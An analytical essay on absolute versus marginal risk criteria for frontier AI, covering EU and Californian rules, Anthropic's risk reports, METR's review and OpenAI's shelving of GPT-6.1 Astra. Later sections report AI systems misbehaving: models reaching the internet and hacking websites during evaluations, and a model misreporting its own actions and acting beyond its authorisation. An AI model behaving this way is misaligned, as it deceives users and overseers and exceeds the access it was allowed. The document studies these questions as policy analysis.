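The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale attacks and loss of control. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

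The Code's rule on accepting risk is mainly absolute, but the developer chooses the limit. Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. They state which tiers are acceptable, allow a margin for error, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. The tiers apply to one model at a time, so they do not limit the total risk from all developers.

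The requirements for security against theft work differently. Commitment 6 exempts a model from them if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is a marginal criterion whose baseline moves as better open-weight models are released. If a closed model came out in January and a more capable open-weight model appeared in July, the closed model's developer would no longer have to meet these requirements.

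The exemption covers the case in which comparison with a rival is easiest to defend, because a thief capable of stealing a model's weights could probably also run a downloaded model and would usually know about the best ones. But the exemption doesn't account for a thief who could combine two models with different strengths. It is also unclear when one model is inferior to another, since a model can be weaker on most tasks but better at one dangerous task.

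Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing comparisons with open models for security, but find it less clear whether a developer may also use a competitor's model to justify weaker safeguards against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair.

Another provision lets developers skip some requirements, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks they have already found acceptable. The developer must know the reference model well, foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and find that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks.

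This is close to the equivalence test for medical devices, and it could save much repeated work on minor updates. It is also somewhat better protected against drift, because the reference model should normally have gone through the full assessment, which makes it harder to justify each model by the one before it. But like any limit on single models, it does not cap the total risk.

### California's SB 53

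California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law specifies which risks they must consider but not how much risk is acceptable, so it relies on the limits that companies set for themselves.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

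"Materially contribute" is a much broader test than "uniquely enable". If two models each gave an attacker important help, both could have contributed materially, even if the attacker could have succeeded with either one alone.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already get publicly, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots). A model does not create a catastrophic risk under the law merely by repeating a procedure described in a university textbook. The exclusion does not apply if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot. In effect, the exclusion sets a baseline without AI, so developers cannot cite one another's models as a reason to disregard dangerous information.

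The baseline is not completely fixed, because public knowledge grows. Someone could also post a chatbot's answer on a website, and it is debatable whether the website would then count as a source other than a foundation model. If it did, AI-generated information could gradually enter a baseline meant to leave it out. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that plans a project, corrects a novice's mistakes or carries out a cyberattack does more than supply text that exists elsewhere.

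Developers have responded to the new laws partly by writing separate documents. Anthropic's policy leaves compliance with laws such as SB 53 to other frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term "systemic risk". Its definition of loss of control includes conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which closely follows the Californian wording. A company can therefore make stricter promises in its voluntary policy than in the document it relies on for legal compliance.

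### Criticism of the policies and the replies

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects to this separation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its main policy with a weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. He also criticises version 3 for dropping the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had been to the company's disadvantage, including its position on SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of the Mythos model. These decisions are evidence of how Anthropic has behaved, but they don't replace a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

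Karnofsky replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might remove key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair correction, but it is also a reason not to put too much weight on the present commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. They think the net effect depends on how Anthropic implements the change and how its competitors react.

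Williams and Freund also note that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. METR's review partly addresses this, since METR saw a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, and published a disagreement with the company. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended on the redacted material. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits important information, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at other times.

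SaferAI's criticism has focused on vague thresholds. It called Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision a step backwards because the company had moved from specific tests and requirements towards qualitative descriptions that leave more to its judgement. Anthropic said it made the change because tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its Board to approve each one beforehand.

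The history of the threshold for automated research gives some support to both sides. Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had been difficult to define in practice, so a precise test from February would have needed correcting. But Anthropic was also redefining the threshold in the months before declaring that it had been met, and the July wording excluded one case that some readers might have counted as AI already doubling the pace.

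Khlaaf and Myers West make a more basic objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), arguing that AI companies and allied safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should be made democratically, and that they use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards. Nuclear and defence systems must meet established risk thresholds, and Khlaaf and Myers West see no reason to exempt AI models used in such settings.

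Koessler and colleagues prefer capability thresholds for now because, they argue, nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to apply a nuclear-style limit. That explains the lack of a number, but not why the company that profits from a release should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic largely concedes this point in its policy, which recommends that third parties make the decision for all relevant developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes principles for legislation. Under these principles, as Mathur describes them, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model whose risks they considered unacceptable.

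Companies may have a commercial reason to compare themselves with competitors, since they may fear that stricter rules would put them at a disadvantage. Williams and colleagues reply that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and skilled staff, give a company more influence over future regulation and protect it after an accident. They do not estimate how large these benefits are. A company that expects them to outweigh the cost of its safeguards would have little need for a competitor clause.

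## Cases where the two criteria give opposite verdicts

Developers publish few numbers about risk, so the conflict between absolute and marginal criteria is clearest in invented cases. In the three below, the absolute criterion limits the yearly risk of some catastrophe from all systems together to 10 in 100,000. The marginal criterion allows each release to add at most 1 in 100,000, and the fixed baseline is 2 in 100,000.

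- An open-weight model joins many similar ones and raises the total from 30.0 to 30.1 in 100,000.
- A model with a dangerous ability that no earlier model had raises the total from 2 to 6.
- A defensive system, which finds and repairs software flaws, lowers the total from 40 to 30.

### Three releases under four rules

The last column applies the US nuclear limits on core damage to the total risk from all AI systems instead of to one reactor. All figures are per 100,000 a year.

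| Release | Absolute limit of 10 | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline of 2 | Nuclear two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model (30.0 to 30.1) | Fail (20.1 over) | Pass (adds 0.1) | Fail (28.1 above) | Fail, on a boundary |
| New ability (2 to 6) | Pass (4 under) | Fail (adds 4) | Fail (4 above) | Fail (adds 4) |
| Defensive system (40 to 30) | Fail (20 over) | Pass (removes 10) | Fail (28 above) | Pass (lowers the total) |

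The absolute limit and the rolling baseline give opposite verdicts on every release, and none of the three releases passes all four rules.

The rolling baseline counts only the 0.1 that the open-weight model adds, while the absolute limit also counts the 30 that was there before. The model's developer could fairly object that refusing it would still leave the total at three times the limit. The better argument for refusal is that a rolling baseline would permit every release in a long series. Raising the total from 2 to 30 takes 280 releases of this size, and an absolute limit would have stopped them after the eightieth. Once the total reaches 30, refusing new models can't bring it back under the limit, and developers can't withdraw the open-weight models they have already released.

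This model only just fails the nuclear standard, because its increase of 0.1 in 100,000 is exactly where the NRC starts to require a total below the ceiling. The NRC would probably object to a slightly smaller increase too, since the total is three times the ceiling.

The model with the new ability passes the absolute limit because the total risk was well below it, although this one release takes up half of the remaining room. The rolling and fixed baselines give the same verdict here only because both start at 2. The release raises the rolling baseline to 6. A second developer whose copy adds 0.5 would then pass against the rolling baseline but fail against the fixed one, because the total would be 4.5 above the fixed level of 2. A rolling baseline therefore makes it harder to introduce a dangerous ability than to copy one.

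Someone who considers a risk of 10 in 100,000 tolerable might see no reason to reject a model that leaves the total at 6. But the estimate for a new ability is likely to be the least reliable, because nobody has seen what people do with it. The NRC limits the size of each increase in risk partly for this reason. A developer could also release the ability in stages, perhaps starting with a few vetted users, and check the estimate before releasing it more widely.

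### Why a limit can reject a system that lowers risk

The defensive system fails under the absolute limit and the fixed baseline because both rules apply only to the total risk after release. That total is 30, and the rules permit 10 and 3 respectively. The risk without the system would be 40, which is also unacceptable under both rules, but neither involves comparing the two options. A regulator who applied either rule literally would block the release and leave the risk at 40.

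An absolute limit can prevent society from reaching the acceptable level of risk. Suppose three defensive systems would each lower the total risk by 10. Together they would bring it from 40 to 10, which meets the limit. But a regulator judging them one at a time would reject the first because it would still leave the total at 30, above the limit, and so the total would stay at 40.

A regulator could avoid this by also accepting any release that lowers the total:

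R ≤ L, or R < B

The nuclear rule works this way for reductions, so the defensive system passes. But the exception has a weakness, because a system that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. Suppose it adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk by helping attackers and removes 15 by helping defenders, for the net reduction of 10. If the developer could give access only to defenders, so that the risk added through attackers fell to 1, the total would be 26 instead of 30. Both versions qualify for the exception, so the rule gives the developer no reason to choose the safer one. The NRC guards against this by examining each change in a package as well as the combined effect.

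### When the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

Researchers could misjudge every risk by the same factor, for instance if ten times as many people attempt attacks as they assumed. The next table gives each rule's verdicts if the true risks are a tenth of the estimates, equal to them, or ten times as high, in that order. The fixed baseline is also an estimate, so it changes by the same factor, but the limit of 10 and the permitted increase of 1 stay the same.

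| Release | Absolute limit | Rolling baseline | Fixed baseline | Nuclear two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Pass, fail, fail | Pass, pass, pass | Fail, fail, fail | Pass, fail, fail |
| New ability | Pass, pass, fail | Pass, fail, fail | Pass, fail, fail | Pass, fail, fail |
| Defensive system | Pass, fail, fail | Pass, pass, pass | Fail, fail, fail | Pass, pass, pass |

The size of the error affects the absolute verdict for all three releases, but it affects the verdict under the rolling baseline only for the new ability. This is an advantage of marginal criteria when estimates are poor, because a reduction remains a reduction at any scale and a small increase can often grow tenfold before it exceeds the allowance. But the verdict under the rolling baseline is stable because it does not depend on the total, so the open-weight model passes whether the total after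 release is about 3 or about 300 in 100,000.

For the new ability, the absolute limit and the rolling baseline would give the same verdict if the risk estimates were off by a factor of ten in either direction. If the true risks are a tenth of the estimates, the model adds 0.4 and passes both. If they are ten times the estimates, the total reaches 60 and the model fails both.

Researchers could also be right about the existing risk and wrong only about what the new system does:

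- **Open-weight model.** If it adds 1 instead of 0.1, all four verdicts stay the same, although it only just passes under the rolling baseline. If it adds 0.01, it becomes small enough for the NRC to consider whatever the total, but its prospects would still be poor with a total three times the ceiling.
- **New ability.** If it adds 0.4 instead of 4, the total is 2.4 and the model passes all four rules. If it adds 40, the total is 42 and the model fails all four.
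- **Defensive system.** If attackers gain 50 instead of 5, the total rises to 75. If defenders remove only 1.5 instead of 15, it rises to 43.5. Either way the system fails all four rules.

The defensive system's benefit is the risk it removes through defenders minus the risk it adds through attackers, so an error about only one of these effects can turn a reduction in risk into an increase. The table didn't show this because scaling every figure equally can't have that effect. An evaluator would need to estimate both effects well before relying on an exception for systems that lower risk.

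### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under version 3 of its safety framework, rates marginal and absolute risk for four threats. It defines marginal risk as the risk Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

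| Threat | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models inside organisations | Very low but not negligible | No sign of consistent dangerous goals, limited ability to act covertly, monitoring |
| Automated research | Very low | Models far from able to replace researchers |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters and other safeguards on the more capable models |
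| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Models not capable enough |

Anthropic gives each threat a single rating, which it says it believes holds for both absolute and marginal risk.

The equal ratings are easy to understand for automated research and new weapons, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability still lacks it when every developer has a similar model. For known weapons, the equal ratings depend on the assumption that all developers use safeguards like Anthropic's. Anthropic notes in the same document that widely known techniques can get past the refusals of most current models without such filters. The real industry could therefore be much more dangerous than the one Anthropic rated.

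Suppose five developers are separate sources of risk. Anthropic's marginal risk is 0.2 in 100,000, and each of the other four adds 3. Anthropic's version of absolute risk is 1.0, because it assumes that all five developers add 0.2 each. The actual total is 12.2, which exceeds the limit of 10 in the worked cases. Both of Anthropic's ratings could therefore be low and correct while total risk was too high.

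The absolute criterion is more useful for detecting a decline in safeguards. If Anthropic removed its filters because an open-weight model already gave the same help, its marginal risk might stay near zero. Its absolute risk would rise sharply, because that is assessed as if every developer had removed its filters. Readers could see from the difference between the two ratings that the company was relying on its competitors' carelessness.

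The verbal scale also makes it hard to see a difference. Anthropic does not attach numbers to "very low" or "low", so in the example above, 0.2 and 1.0 could receive the same label even though one is five times the other. Without numbers, nobody can check the ratings against a limit such as 1 in 10,000. For automated research, Anthropic writes that it has no internal consensus on a specific likelihood.

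Anthropic based its decision to continue on "a societal cost-benefit test" rather than a numerical limit of either kind. It concluded that its work to date passes this test because staying among the leading developers lets it spread safety practices and inform policymakers. It applies similar reasoning to the risk from new weapons. Broader filters could obstruct beneficial research in the life sciences, and Anthropic is unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth what society would lose. Under an absolute limit, a risk above the limit would be unacceptable however burdensome compliance was.

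Anthropic's caveat about marginal risk is that building powerful models may help others build them sooner. Competitors can train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, learn from leaks, or attract more investment once Anthropic has shown that a product sells. The company isn't sure whether faster progress raises or lowers risk overall, because it would leave less time for safety research and regulation but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states.

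A marginal verdict could change if releasing a model leads a competitor to release sooner. Suppose a model directly adds a risk of 0.1 in 100,000 over the next year, and its release brings forward by six months a competitor's model that adds 2 in 100,000 a year. The earlier arrival adds about 1 in 100,000 over that year, so the release is responsible for about 1.1 in total, which is above the permitted increase of 1. A comparison that includes the competitor's model in the baseline would count only the 0.1.

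### What METR found lacking

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers one of the four threats in the February report. It applies to Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in Anthropic's analysis, and to less capable ones.

Anthropic's tests no longer helped much to rule out the danger. On one internal set of research tasks, the company had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore also reported that, in a survey of 16 technical staff, none thought the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

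METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noted, based on its own earlier research, that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Even if all 15 answers had been negative and the respondents were a random sample, almost a fifth of technical staff could still disagree.

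METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The survey hints at the same problem. The typical participant estimated that the model had doubled their productivity, though reportedly none expected it to replace a junior colleague. Estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, so they are weak evidence of the actual gain, but they show why the ability to replace researchers is too narrow a test.

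METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. That evidence supports the rating but could not have supported the decision to release the model, because it did not exist at the time. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise questions, and other measures that would give earlier warning. The summary of its findings does not cover whether marginal and absolute risk deserved the same rating.

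### The August ratings

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that the company again considers both absolute and marginal risk. But thezvi and the press coverage each give only one rating per threat, and neither says whether the absolute and marginal ratings differ for any threat.

Anthropic raised its rating to "low" for misalignment in high-stakes settings, which corresponds to sabotage in the February document. According to thezvi, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because of greater uncertainty and recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase works like a safety margin, since the rating rose more than the company's best estimate did.

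*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic formalised its analysis of misalignment more than its analysis of the other threats. In thezvi's account, the company divides misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but widespread, and unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each kind, the calculation is:

Risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

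A product of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If each of the three quantities is slightly more than twice its estimate, the product is ten times too low. The last quantity is hard to estimate when safeguards fail unnoticed. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company discovered this only in a later review. Because of such evidence, thezvi would lean toward rating the risk "medium".

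The rating for automated research was also "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, describes this as unchanged, but the February rating was "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. Anthropic also addressed the partial acceleration that METR had said was missing in February. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

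For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low" because its filters had not covered contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap therefore already existed when Anthropic published the February rating, which relied on the filters. The correction affects both marginal and absolute risk, because both depend on whether Anthropic's own safeguards work. If one step on the verbal scale stood for a factor of ten, which Anthropic does not say, the error in the February rating would have been as large as those in the worked cases.

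### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found that the model did not meet OpenAI's standards for safety and alignment, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI's reported reasons also include a comparison with its previous model.

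Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems to the Wall Street Journal. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the interview, explains them:

- The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- It exceeded its authorisation, by continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

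The model was better than earlier ones at completing demanding tasks without help and less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI evidently decided that the gain did not make up for the worse behaviour.

These accounts do not mention a competitor's model as a reason for the decision. The Greek account mentions Anthropic only as a rival for software developers' business and as another company calling for slower development. By contrast, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it compared the model with other companies' open-weight models.

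The stated grounds combine two kinds of test. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed standard for a single model's behaviour. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is a marginal test, whose baseline is the developer's previous model and so changes with each release. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which it does not name.

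The two criteria can give opposite results. Suppose OpenAI allowed a model to exceed its authorisation in at most 5% of test tasks. If the previous model did so in 3% and the new one in 4%, the new model would meet the standard but be worse than its predecessor. If the figures were 8% and 6%, the new model would be an improvement but still miss the standard. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed both criteria, so its case doesn't show which one would take priority when they conflict.

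OpenAI may not require every measure to be at least as good as in the last model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, but describes Astra's written reasoning as harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway. Neither criterion limits the total risk from all AI systems. The accounts of the September decision give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large a measurement error would have reversed it.
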